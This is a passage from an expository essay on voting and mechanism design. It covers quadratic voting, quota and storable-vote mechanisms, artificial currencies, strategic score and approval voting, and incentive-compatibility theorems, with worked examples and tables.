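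If support and opposition balance on average, there is an equilibrium in which voters buy votes nearly in proportion to the strength of their preferences. In an electorate of N voters, a typical voter buys on the order of N^(−1/4) votes, or about half as many when the electorate is 16 times as large.

The equilibrium is different if one side has the advantage. Suppose the average value favours B, and everyone else's votes give B a lead of 1. A single opponent could overturn that lead for little more than $1, and many would find this worthwhile. B's supporters must therefore buy enough votes that only the most extreme opponents would still try. When even a slight lead settles the outcome, the equilibrium includes such extremists. Each buys enough votes to reverse the result, while an ordinary voter in an electorate of N people buys on the order of 1/N votes. When an extremist appears, the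 result is usually inefficient, because the extremist's side should have lost. But the chance that the electorate contains one is also of order 1/N, so it falls to about a tenth when the electorate grows tenfold.

Besides restricting which preferences voters can have, quadratic voting gives up strategy-proofness, because a voter's best number of votes depends on how close they expect the result to be. It is also efficient only in the limit, as the number of voters grows.

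### Objections to quadratic voting

Different beliefs about p can reverse the result. Suppose B's supporters have $60 at stake in total and its opponents $40. If the supporters think an extra vote changes B's chance of winning by 0.01 and the opponents think it changes it by 0.02, the supporters buy 0.3 votes and the opponents 0.4. Lalley and Weyl's theorem assumes that everyone knows the distribution of values, which rules out lasting differences of this kind.

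Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion a more serious weakness. One person who casts ten votes pays $100. If ten people cast one vote each, they pay $10 in total for the same effect, so a group can save money by spreading its votes evenly among its members. A single voter with several false identities can do the same. Georgescu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Weyl that found quadratic voting somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion and fraud. They also propose a stricter test for collusion, which counts an agreement only if no member pays more as a result, because selfish members would not join otherwise.

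Wealth matters because the number of votes people buy depends on their willingness to pay. If losing a dollar matters a tenth as much to one voter as to another, the first will buy ten times as many votes for the same benefit. Charging the square of the number of votes reduces this advantage, since ten times as many votes cost a hundred times as much, but doesn't remove it.

In 2017, Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed replacing dollars with credits. Each voter gets the same number of credits to divide among several yes-or-no questions. If the questions are equally close, a voter again does best by casting votes in proportion to intensity. With 100 credits and two questions worth 4 and 3, the voter casts 8 and 6 votes, using 64 and 36 credits. But a voter with 40 and 30 at stake casts the same votes, so the votes show which question matters more to a voter but not how much the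 voter cares overall.

Credits also work only if voters have something else to spend them on. With a single yes-or-no question, everyone spends the whole budget on it, and the result is the same as under majority voting. Georgescu and colleagues define a version for one election with several alternatives, in which voters can buy votes for some and against others. A voter may then have to abandon their favourite. Suppose a voter with 50 credits ranks A, B, C, and only B and C have a chance. The best ballot is 5 votes for B and 5 against C, which leaves nothing for A. Under score voting, the voter could have supported A as strongly as B without losing any influence over the contest between B and C.

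### Quotas on strong claims

If payments are unavailable, a designer can make a strong claim count against later ones. Guo and Hörner say that when a good is allocated repeatedly, preferences are private and there are no payments, only this link between current and future decisions can elicit the truth. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed how much such links can achieve in general.

In Schmitz and Tröger's example, each of two voters has a value for B over A that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Selecting the alternative with the greater total reported value, with a coin toss for ties, does not induce honest reports in a single decision, because a voter with a value of 1 would report 2.

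Now suppose the voters face four such decisions and must report each of the four values exactly once. If the other voter is equally likely to report any value on a given decision, B's chance of winning there is:

| Voter 1's report | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |

Voter 1 can exaggerate a value of 1 only by understating a value of 2 on another decision. Honest reports on those two decisions are worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8, or 2.375, to voter 1. Swapping the reports is worth 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8, or 2.125, which is a quarter of a unit less.

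Similar reasoning applies to any ex ante efficient rule. If a voter swaps their own reports between decisions, the other voters still face the same overall mix of reports, so on average they are unaffected. If the swap benefited the voter who made it, a rule that made the same swap automatically would help that voter and hurt nobody, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

The quota fits a voter's true values only approximately. Suppose voter 1 has values of 2, 2, 1 and −1 on the four decisions. The voter could satisfy the quota with a single lie, but a different set of reports is better:

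| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Fewest lies | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Best reports | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 3.25 |

One surplus value leads to three lies, because each report displaces the next. Jackson and Sonnenschein's definition of approximate truthfulness did not allow for such chains. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the definition to allow more lies and shows that the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

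With that correction, the theorem is:

*Take any ex ante efficient rule for a decision with finitely many alternatives and finitely many possible utility functions. Let K copies of the decision arise, let the utility functions be independent across voters and across copies with known probabilities, and let each voter's total utility be the sum over the copies. Then there are quota rules with approximately truthful equilibria under which the chance that any copy has a different outcome from the efficient one tends to zero as K grows.*

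Quotas work largely because of the law of large numbers. Among 100 decisions, a voter can expect a value of 2 about 25 times, give or take 4. Among 10,000, the number is about 2,500, give or take 43, so the typical mismatch with the quota falls from about 4% of the decisions to 0.4%. With K decisions, the share on which voters must lie is at most of order 1/√K.

A voter who is as truthful as the quota permits also gets nearly the intended utility whatever the others do, and the gains from joint deviations vanish. With more than two voters, these results require the rule to check whether a group's reports line up suspiciously with another voter's and, if so, replace them with random ones.

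### What quotas assume

Independence prevents voters from knowing where a strong claim is most useful. Suppose instead that voter 1, who has values of 2 and 1 on two decisions, knows that voter 2 will report 1 on the first and −1 on the second. If voter 1 reports honestly, B wins the first decision and the second goes to a coin toss, for an expected utility of 2.5. If voter 1 swaps the two reports, B wins both, which is worth 3. Voters with such knowledge would make strong claims on contested decisions instead of important ones. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) cites a 2010 result by Rafael Hortala-Vallve that no nontrivial rule linking finitely many yes-or-no decisions can entirely remove such opportunities.

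Quotas therefore give up strategy-proofness. They also link decisions, whereas Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem assumes that each decision stands alone. One could treat four yes-or-no decisions as a single choice among 16 combinations, but the theorem would then apply only if voters could have any utilities for those combinations. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow only utilities that are sums of separate values for each decision, which excludes a voter who wants a new school only if the town also builds a road to it. Even with these restrictions, a quota reaches full efficiency only in the limit, as the number of linked decisions grows.

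Ball and Kattwinkel bound the average error for a finite number of decisions. For each voter, they measure the mismatch between the voter's true values and the quota as a share of the decisions, then multiply it by one less than the number of possible values. The average error is at most the sum of these results over all voters. In the example with values of 2, 2, 1 and −1, a mismatch of one quarter can thus affect up to three quarters of the decisions.

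The guarantee is much better when there are only two possible values. If a regulator gives a doctor with 100 patients a quota for prescribing a painkiller, at most five patients on average get the wrong treatment. If the doctor has many patients and the quota is one percentage point too low, fewer than 2% get the wrong treatment.

Ball and Kattwinkel also show that, as the number of linked decisions grows, quotas can approximate a rule if and only if payments could make that rule truthful for a single decision. Truthful here means that honesty is the best choice on average. Adding payments to the linked decisions would not increase the set of rules that can be approximated.

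Linking can succeed even where payments fail. If the buyer and seller in the example face many separate deals and must report each of their five possible values equally often, they make nearly all the worthwhile trades. This still works if they can walk away afterwards, as long as they must accept or reject all the deals together. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined rule for this case, under which the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of deals.

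### Storable votes

Quotas require the designer to know how often each intensity occurs. *Storable votes* (Casella 2005) proposes a simpler budget that doesn't need this information. A committee meets regularly to decide yes-or-no questions, and each member receives one vote per meeting, which they can cast or save. The paper's main example is the European Central Bank's monthly decisions on interest rates.

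The simplest case has two members and two meetings. At the second meeting, both cast all the votes they have. A member with more votes than the other always gets their preferred outcome. A member with fewer votes gets it only when the two agree, which is half the time. If they have equal votes, each gets it three quarters of the time, because a coin toss settles their disagreements.

Casting a vote at the first meeting therefore raises a member's chance of success there by a quarter, whether or not the other member casts one, and lowers the chance at the second meeting by the same amount. The member should cast the vote at the first meeting if the first question matters more to them than the second is likely to. If intensities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold for casting it is an intensity of 1/2.

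Under these assumptions, each member's expected utility over the two meetings is 0.25 with ordinary majority voting and 0.281 with storable votes, on a scale where random decisions yield 0. Always satisfying the member who cares more would yield 0.333, so storable votes achieve three eighths of the possible improvement. Members don't need to calculate their threshold precisely, because any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives some gain here. Casella proves that, with two members, storable votes are better than ordinary ones whenever there is more than one meeting, and that their relative advantage grows with the number of meetings.

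With three or five members and only two meetings, however, storable votes do slightly worse than majority voting if all intensities are equally likely. Suppose one of three members saves a vote. At the last meeting, that member has two votes and the others have one each. If the member disagrees with both of them, a coin toss decides, although nothing suggests that the member cares more about this question than the others do. The member has an extra vote only because an earlier question mattered little to them. Such cases matter less with more meetings or if extreme intensities are rarer.

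Casella and Gelman (2008) adapted the idea to large referendums, giving each voter a regular vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add to any one of them. They report that people in experiments also cast more votes when they care more.

Storable votes drop the same premises as quotas. They make voters trade one decision against another and require equilibrium play instead of strategy-proofness. They are not fully efficient, because the number of votes a member casts conveys preference intensity much less precisely than a reported utility.

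### Artificial currencies

An artificial currency extends a vote budget to repeated choices about who gets something. Each person receives tokens that are worthless elsewhere and in each round uses them to bid for a resource, such as computing time. A designer can imitate a mechanism with real payments by giving each person roughly as many tokens as they would expect to pay in money under that mechanism over all rounds. Someone who overbids in one round then has too few tokens for a later round that matters more to them. As the number of rounds grows, both the loss of welfare and the gain from misreporting shrink toward zero, according to a 2021 result by Artur Gorokh and colleagues.

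Another approach tracks promised utility instead of tokens. A person who claims a high value today gives up some of the benefit the designer had promised for later rounds. This makes honest reporting exactly optimal on average and usually approaches efficiency faster than tokens do.

Both approaches set budgets or promises based on how likely different values are. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) argues that past data are a poor guide to these odds, because people may have manipulated their reports under earlier rules. It assumes instead that the designer can sometimes audit the winner of a round and learn how much the resource was worth to them. The audit comes too late to take the resource back, so the only possible punishment is worse treatment in future rounds.

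Dai and colleagues construct a rule for K people that keeps the total expected welfare loss below a multiple of K², however many rounds there are. A loss of at least order K is unavoidable. The rule uses people's reports to estimate how often each person should win, and people can flag estimates they consider wrong. It also uses audits, so the designer doesn't have to rely entirely on what people say. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the bound on audits for a million rounds is twice that for a thousand.

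Tokens, like voting credits, don't show how much someone cares overall, because a person's budget doesn't grow when everything on offer is unusually valuable to them. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, compare tokens with wasteful burdens such as queues and paperwork, which reveal how much a person cares overall but destroy some of the benefit. In the token system they study, people spread a fixed budget over many items, and their chance of getting each one is proportional to the tokens they place on it.

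With a single item, token bids don't show how much each person wants it, because everyone who wants it will bid their whole budget. If high values are rare, tokens may secure only a tiny fraction of the best possible benefit, net of any waste. Separate queues for each item can do equally badly in other cases. But Cai and colleagues prove that if values are independent across people and items, the better of the two methods always secures at least 1/3.80 (about 26%) of the best possible net benefit, even when having one item makes others less valuable. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the guarantee rises to almost a third.

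## The case that exact truthfulness is too strict a test

Quadratic voting and storable votes give up strategy-proofness, and their supporters judge them by the outcomes when voters act in their own interest. Score voting can be judged the same way. Voters will exaggerate, but this matters only if the group gets a worse alternative than a strategy-proof rule would have given it. For spatial decisions, such as where to put a facility, Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, find a class of rules that voters can manipulate without harming the outcome.

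### How strategic voters use scores

In a large election, a ballot matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, use a model by Roger Myerson and Robert Weber in which voters have a view of how likely each tie is, and one more ballot does not noticeably change those chances. If p_AB measures the chance of a tie between A and B, giving them scores of s(A) and s(B) is worth

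p_AB × (s(A) − s(B)) × (u(A) − u(B))

to the voter. The value of the whole ballot is the sum of these terms over all pairs of alternatives.

Suppose a voter has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C. Each extra point for B adds 0.6p_BC to the voter's expected utility by helping B beat C, and subtracts 0.4p_AB by helping B beat A, where p_BC and p_AB are the chances that the point decides each contest. The net effect is the same whether the voter has already given B 10 points or 90, so the voter should give B the highest possible score if it is positive and the lowest if it is negative.

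When all voters give every candidate either the highest or the lowest score, score voting turns into approval voting. Núñez and Laslier prove that every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners, no matter how many scores voters can choose from.

A fixed budget of points doesn't prevent exaggeration either. Under cumulative voting, voters divide a number of points among the alternatives. Each of a voter's points helps them most on the same alternative, so each voter puts all their points on one alternative, and the rule turns into plurality voting. If everyone expects a contest between two particular alternatives, nobody has a reason to support a third, so every alternative that would beat at least one other by majority wins in some equilibrium.

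The argument fails in small groups, where a single ballot can change which ties occur. In an example by Núñez and Laslier, seven voters score three alternatives at 0, 1 or 2. One of them values A at 0, B at 6 and C at 1, and gives B the full 2 points. The other six ballots give A 6 points, C 5 and, with equal probability, B 2, 3 or 4. If this voter gives C 2 points, C wins, which is worth 1. Giving C no points is also worth 1 on average, because A wins unless B ties with it. Giving C 1 point is worth 1.11 on average, because it creates a tie between A and C that B sometimes joins. Even so, *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, concludes that extra grades do not significantly alter the set of possible winners in small elections.

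### What approval ballots still reveal

A strategic approval ballot can still depend on intensities. If a voter thinks all ties are equally likely, the formula above implies that they should approve every alternative whose utility to them is above the average. A voter with utilities of (1, 0.6, 0) approves A and B, while one with (1, 0.2, 0) approves only A.

This information can disappear once voters know who is ahead. Suppose that 1,000 voters have the three sets of utilities from the earlier worked example:

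| Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Approve if all ties seem equally likely | Approve if A and B lead the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 1, 0.6, 0 | A and B | A |
| 340 | 0.3, 1, 0 | B | B |
| 320 | 0.4, 0.3, 1 | C | A and C |
| Totals for A, B, C | 570, 640, 320 | 340, 680, 320 | 660, 340, 320 |

B has the highest total utility and wins when there are no polls. But if a poll shows B first and A second, a tie between them becomes far more likely than any other tie, so each voter approves whichever of the two they prefer. C could matter only by tying with B, so voters approve C if they prefer it to B. A now wins, with 89% of the best available welfare. A second poll would show A ahead of B, and nobody would have a reason to change their ballot again.

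In any equilibrium with such a clear order of first, second and third, only rankings affect the ballots. The leader must also beat every other alternative by majority, because more voters prefer it to the runner-up than prefer the runner-up to it, and even fewer prefer any other alternative to it. Strategic score voting then picks the winner that many people would want an ordinal rule to pick, but it ignores the intensities that were the reason for using scores.

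*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage 2013) used simulated elections to estimate how often a group of voters could gain by changing their ballots together under eight rules. Approval and score voting were among the most vulnerable, along with the Borda count. The Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and recounts, was the least vulnerable. These figures measure how often voters can gain from strategy, but not how much the electorate loses when they do.

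### Voters who see only two classes

Approval voting is strategy-proof if every voter sorts the alternatives into two classes, acceptable ones worth 1 and unacceptable ones worth 0. Approving another acceptable alternative can only change the winner to that alternative, and withdrawing approval from an unacceptable one can only make it lose, so a voter does best by approving exactly the acceptable alternatives, whatever the others do. The winner is then the alternative that satisfies the most voters, so it also maximises total utility.

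The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out a strategyproof approval vote when voters sort the alternatives into only two classes, because those voters cannot hold every possible ranking. Adding a third class brings the problem back. A voter who values B at 0.6, between her best and worst alternatives, must decide whether to approve it, and the answer depends on which tie her ballot is more likely to break. Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, notes that approval voting allows more than one sincere ballot. Defenders of approval voting can therefore say that much of the strategy in it is a choice among sincere ballots, although that choice can still lead the group to a worse alternative.

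### Tolerating small gains

Some designers relax the honesty requirement to allow lies that gain a voter very little. Bhaskar and Ghosh found that exactly strategy-proof rules have large distortion, but for any tolerated gain δ between 0 and 1, they construct a rule with distortion close to 1.

Adding noise to the count is one way to build such a rule. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, start from any rule without chance and find, for each alternative, the smallest number of ballots d that would have to change for it to win. They then draw the winner with probabilities proportional to

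1 − ξd, or zero if this is negative, where ξ = δ/(m(m + 1 + δ)).

The original winner has d = 0 and is always the most likely choice. With three alternatives and δ = 0.001, ξ is about 1/12,000. Suppose A is the original winner, B would need 4,000 changed ballots to win, and C would need 20,000. Then A has a 60% chance of winning, B has a 40% chance, and C cannot win. One ballot changes an alternative's d by at most 1, which changes each alternative's chance of winning by at most δ/m. A voter whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 therefore cannot gain more than δ by lying.

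Birrell and Pass wrote for ranking ballots, but their argument works equally well for scores. Changing one ballot can narrow the gap between two totals by at most 2 points, so the winner's total is at most about 24,000 below the highest. In an electorate of 100 million, the highest total is at least 33 million if every voter gives a favourite the full score. With honest ballots, the group therefore gets more than 99.9% of the best possible welfare.

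Birrell and Pass prove that if the tolerance δ shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of voters n grows, only Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules remain. Protection against collusion also weakens quickly, because the limit on a group's combined gain grows with the square of its size. At δ = 0.001, the limit restricts ten colluding voters but not a thousand.

A more basic difficulty is that the welfare guarantee holds only if voters are honest, and they may lie even when they gain little from it. In a large electorate, nobody gains much from any ballot. *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* proves that, when a rule treats voters alike and their utilities are well behaved, gains from misreporting are limited if and only if each voter's influence vanishes as the electorate grows. People who bother to vote despite having so little to gain may also bother to exaggerate.

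The effects of many lies can add up, even if each is small. Suppose 1,000 voters set a tax rate between 0 and 100 by averaging their reports, and each dislikes a rate in proportion to its distance from their ideal. If 600 want a rate of 30 and 400 want 35, honest reports give a rate of 32. No single voter can move the average by more than 0.1. But if everyone votes strategically, the 600 report 0, the others report 87.5 on average, and the rate is 35. The voters' combined distance from their ideals rises from 2,400 to 3,000. Under the median rule, which is exactly strategy-proof, the rate would be 30 and the combined distance 2,000.

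### Checking ballots at random

Another approach gives voters a positive reason to be honest. Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, propose a rule that nearly always counts the ballots in the usual way. With a small probability q, it instead picks one voter and two simple lotteries at random, and carries out whichever lottery that voter's ballot rates higher. They compare this to a tax audit. A false report can only hurt a voter who is audited, so honesty is best if an audit is sufficiently more likely than a near-tie. For cardinal rules, this leads most voters in a large electorate to report nearly their true utilities.

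The proof requires voters to believe that the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/n as the electorate grows. This is reasonable if they are sure that one alternative is well ahead, but the condition can easily fail if they are unsure of the result. With a million voters and a q of 1%, each voter has one chance in 100 million of being checked. A voter who thinks that A's lead over B is equally likely to be anything from −100,000 to 100,000 points puts the chance of a gap within one point at 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times the chance of being checked. If the voter's uncertainty about the lead grows with the electorate, a larger electorate does not help, because both chances shrink at the same rate.

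Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish propose a standard that applies only in the limit of an infinitely large population. As Núñez and Pivato describe it, honesty must be best in that limit for each person, who regards the others as independent draws from a single distribution in which every type can occur. This test is meaningful for assigning separate goods because, in a large pseudo-market, a person's report still determines which lottery they get, even though it can hardly change the prices.

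A shared decision offers nothing comparable. As the electorate grows, the chance that one ballot changes the outcome tends to zero, so in the limit all reports are equally good for the voter. Score voting therefore passes the test, but so do plurality voting and the Borda count. In any finite electorate, a voter who considers the small chance of a tie still has the same reason to exaggerate. The test is therefore little help in deciding whether a voting rule should use intensities.

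### How bad the equilibria are

Bhaskar and Ghosh also study the rule that selects the alternative with the highest total reported utility. They find that, in general, there is no limit to how much welfare the group can lose in equilibrium. Suppose 100 voters all value A at 1 and B at 0, but all report the reverse. B wins, and the group gets none of the available welfare. No voter can gain by switching alone to an honest ballot, because that would only change the totals from 100–0 to 99–1 in B's favor.

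It is hard to see how voters would arrive at such an equilibrium. Bhaskar and Ghosh find that if voters reach an equilibrium through natural adjustment, distortion is close to 1. One reason to expect mild losses is that, starting from honest ballots, a single voter can change the winner only when the two highest totals are nearly equal, so the first change of winner does the group little harm.

However, the reassuring result for gradual adjustment depends on what prompts voters to adjust, and it does not carry over to an electorate that follows the polls. In the election with 1,000 voters, B leads A by 640 to 570 if everyone reports their utilities honestly. No single voter can close that gap, so nobody gains by changing their ballot and B stays the winner. But if voters act on even a tiny chance of a tie, as in Núñez and Laslier's model, they all exaggerate at once and A wins.

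### The winner-take-all dilemma

Exaggeration can hurt every participant even with only two alternatives. Kikuchi and Koriyama found an example, the winner-take-all dilemma, among groups such as the American states.

Suppose two of three equally large states favour A by 2 percentage points, and the third favours B by 80. If each state casts its whole weight for its majority's choice, A wins by two to one. If each splits its weight in proportion to its people's votes, B wins, and the first two states lose very little. In other votes, one of those two may have the strong preference, so over time all three can gain from splitting.

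Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that proportional splitting is better for every group than any other policy they might all adopt, if there are many groups, their preferences are independent and neither alternative is favoured in advance. Their calculations for the fifty American states and the District of Columbia give the same result. When there are few groups, a small group may still prefer block voting. A 2004 proposal to split Colorado's electoral votes proportionally won 34.1% support.

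Defenders of score voting can reply that an honest rule would not recover the loss. Kikuchi and Koriyama ask in their 2023 paper whether another rule could solve the dilemma, and their impossibility theorem implies that no rule without a dictator can be both honest and fully efficient. With two alternatives and independent preferences, the best honest rule is a weighted majority vote. Block voting is also a weighted majority vote, so if the weights are well chosen, the groups do no worse by exaggerating than they would under the best honest rule.

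States also have a remedy that individual voters lack. Their popular votes are public, so a law could require states to split their weight in proportion to those votes, whereas nobody can check how strongly a private voter feels. But an agreement among only some states may do harm. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite work by De Mouzon and colleagues showing that a regional agreement to pool electoral votes lowers total welfare unless more than about 64% of the states join.

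The defenders' case is stronger when there are three or more alternatives, because voters who exaggerate can still support a compromise. In the earlier example, 1,000 voters have different favourites but share a second choice. If they think all ties are equally likely, they give the full score to both their favourite and the shared second choice, so the second choice wins. Random dictatorship would never select it.

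## What the designer must know, and whether intensities can be compared

In the election with 1,000 voters, B won when voters thought all ties equally likely and lost once a poll put A and B ahead. Rules that make honesty best only on average depend on such expectations by design. Kim's rule works when the chances of each ranking are known, and quotas require the designer to know how often each intensity occurs. Critics doubt that anyone has this knowledge. Many also doubt that utility numbers can be added across voters, as they are in most of the welfare comparisons so far.

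### Honest rankings for every utility function

A ranking ballot does not show a voter's utilities, so a designer who wants honest rankings must make honesty best on average for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Claude d'Aspremont and Bezalel Peleg introduced this requirement, ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility, in 1988. It means that no false ranking may give a voter a better chance of getting their favourite option, or one of their top k options for any k. If a false ranking did raise the favourite's chance, a voter who valued every other option at almost nothing would submit it.

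*Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) shows that many rules meet this requirement if voters consider all rankings equally likely. A rule then meets it if it treats all alternatives alike and a winner still wins after moving up one place on a ballot. The Borda count and plurality rule both qualify if they break ties suitably.

This success depends on an exact coincidence, as an example in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015) shows. Two voters each give 2 points to their first choice, 1.5 to their second and none to their third. Voter 1's ranking breaks ties. Suppose voter 2 ranks the alternatives A, B, C and considers submitting A, C, B instead.

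| Voter 1's ranking | Winner if voter 2 submits A, B, C | Winner if voter 2 submits A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| A, C, B | A | A |
| B, A, C | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C |
| C, B, A | B | C |

By lying, voter 2 gains A when voter 1's ranking is B, A, C and loses it when the ranking is C, A, B. Voter 2 must therefore consider C, A, B at least as likely as B, A, C. If voter 2's true ranking were A, C, B, the lie and its effects would be reversed, so voter 2 would have to consider B, A, C at least as likely as C, A, B. When voter 2's beliefs do not depend on voter 2's own ranking, both conditions hold only if voter 2 considers these two rankings of voter 1's equally likely.

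Majumdar and Sen call independent beliefs generic if no two different sets of ballots that the others might cast have exactly the same probability. Almost all independent beliefs are generic. Their theorem is:

*Let there be at least three alternatives, let voters hold any ranking, and let a rule satisfy unanimity and make no use of chance. If the rule is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible for some generic independent beliefs, it has a dictator.*

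The failures covered by the theorem can be tiny. Suppose voter 1 has the ranking B, A, C with probability 17% and C, A, B with probability 16%, and the other four rankings are equally likely. Voter 2 then gains from the lie only if B is worth less than about 0.02, and never gains more than 0.01. This still violates the requirement, because it must hold for every utility function, however extreme.

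Generic beliefs also exclude the common assumption that voters have the same odds of submitting each ranking. If voters 2 and 3 have the same odds, voter 2 submitting A, B, C and voter 3 submitting B, A, C is exactly as likely as the reverse, and generic beliefs rule out such ties. The theorem therefore does not cover three or more voters with identical odds, the case Kim and many others study. For assigning separate goods, Dasgupta and Mishra (2020), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, show that identical odds offer little escape. If honesty must remain optimal after small changes in the shared odds, every rule that meets this requirement and has a mild monotonicity property is strategy-proof.

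### From honesty on average to strategy-proofness

Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, explains why the weaker requirement achieves so little. Suppose a voter swaps B and C in the ranking A, B, C, D. As in Gibbard's 1977 proof, the chances of A and D must stay the same, though here each chance is an average over the other voters' ballots. Under generic beliefs, these averages stay the same only if A and D each win against exactly the same ballots as before. So the swap can change the winner only from B to C or from C to B.

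If a winner that moves up one place on a ballot must also still win, the swap can never replace C with B. A voter who prefers B to C therefore has no reason to make it, whatever the other voters do. When all rankings are possible, or all single-peaked ones, a rule that deters every swap of neighbouring options also deters every other lie, so the rule is strategy-proof.

Without the monotonicity condition, some absurd rules pass. Suppose three voters choose between A and B, and the alternative with fewer votes wins unless the vote is unanimous. A voter gets their preferred alternative by voting honestly when the other two agree, and by lying when the other two disagree. If the three support A with probabilities of 49%, 47% and 43%, any two of them are slightly more likely to agree than to disagree, so honesty is best on average. With at least three alternatives and no restriction on rankings,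 unanimity is enough to exclude such rules.

### Beliefs that depend on one's own ranking

In the two-voter example, the two conditions conflict only because voter 2 has the same beliefs about voter 1 whichever ranking voter 2 holds. People often take their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and then the conflict can disappear. Bhargava and colleagues assume that each voter thinks the others are more likely to all have the voter's own top k alternatives as their top k than to all have any other set of k. For any rule that satisfies unanimity and Majumdar and Sen's two conditions, they find beliefs of this kind that make honesty best, even after small changes in the beliefs. These beliefs can be arbitrarily close to treating all rankings as equally likely.

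They also proposed a condition that they believed was necessary and sufficient for a rule that satisfies unanimity to pass. *Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"* (Bose and Roy, 2022) gives an example of a rule that passes without meeting this condition, and replaces it with a weaker necessary condition. The proof that the original condition is sufficient still stands.

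The difficulty is that Bhargava and colleagues choose the beliefs to suit the rule. In the example, a voter who ranks the alternatives A, B, C must think another voter is more likely to rank them C, A, B than B, A, C. Yet B, A, C differs from the voter's own ranking on only one pair, while C, A, B differs on two. A voter who expects others to have similar preferences would normally believe the opposite.

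Requiring honesty to be optimal under all positively correlated beliefs brings back the impossibility, at least for efficient rules. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) proves that a rule that meets this requirement need not be strategy-proof, but must be dictatorial if it is efficient. One inefficient rule that meets the requirement keeps a fixed default unless every voter has the same favourite.

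### Can designers estimate the odds?

Defenders of belief-based rules can reply that a designer does not need exact odds if the rule works for every plausible pattern of opinion. Halpern, Li and Procaccia take this approach in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, using standard statistical models of how rankings vary. In the Mallows model, for example, rankings vary around a central ranking, and each additional pair of alternatives that a ranking orders differently from the central one makes it less likely by the same factor.

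They argue that independent draws from a known distribution poorly describe what voters believe. If each of a million voters independently had a 50% probability of supporting a candidate, the candidate's share would typically vary by only 0.05 percentage points. A real voter may well think that a presidential candidate could get anything from 45% to 55%.

Plurality rule passes under all the models that Halpern and colleagues consider. Voters only need to believe that, other things equal, their favourite is more likely to lead a rival in first places than to trail it. Among rules that give fixed points for each place, plurality is the only one that always passes under Mallows beliefs with three alternatives and enough voters. The Borda count fails for any number of voters.

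This answers part of the objection about knowledge, but the rule it supports uses only voters' first choices. The condition also fails in the ordinary case where supporters of a small party have seen the polls. They do not expect their favourite to beat the leading candidates, so they have the familiar reason to vote for someone else.

If the designer estimates the odds from past votes, people may have manipulated those votes, a problem Dai and colleagues raised for repeated allocation. A designer who wants protection against any error in the odds soon has to meet the stricter standard again. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that if a rule is robust when both the distribution of preferences and the voters' strategies are unknown, sincere voting is a best response to anything the others do.

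### What carries over to cardinal rules

Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility requires an honest ranking to be the best report for every voter who holds it, whether they value their second choice at 0.01 or 0.99. A cardinal ballot can separate these voters, and each report then has to be best only for those whose utilities it describes. The theorems on the ordinal condition therefore do not show that intensities are useless.

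The theorems of Majumdar and Sen (2004) and Mishra also cover only rules that do not use chance. They therefore do not apply to random dictatorship or the quadratic lottery, which give voters reason to be honest whatever they believe about other voters. Mishra concludes that designers who want more than strategy-proof rules should look to cardinal rules, lotteries or both. Mishra leaves open whether the equivalence with strategy-proofness extends to rules that use chance. The answer matters for cardinal rules because averaging their outcomes over the intensities behind each ranking produces an ordinal lottery.

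Cardinal rules can still fail when the designer has the wrong odds. In Kim's two-voter example, suppose the rankings B, A, C and C, B, A had chances of 20% and 13% instead of one sixth each. A voter who ranks the alternatives A, B, C would then be indifferent between the two marks if she valued B at about 0.76, not 0.71, and voters who value B between these two figures would mark it dishonestly. A designer who knew the new odds could move the threshold, but Kim's theorem does not cover alternatives that differ in advance. Knowing the odds also does not remove the impossibility that Kikuchi and Koriyama proved.

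### A convention that changes the winner

Even a designer who knew every voter's utilities would need a way to add them up. Since lotteries fix neither the zero nor the unit of a voter's scale, any sum across voters depends on a convention. In the following example with five voters, scaling each voter's utilities from 0 to 1 selects a different winner from setting the worst at 0 and making them sum to 1:

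| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1, worst 0: voters 1 to 3, each | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Best 1, worst 0: voters 4 and 5, each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **1.8** |
| Sum of 1: voters 1 to 3, each | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Sum of 1: voters 4 and 5, each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.875** | **2** | **1.125** |

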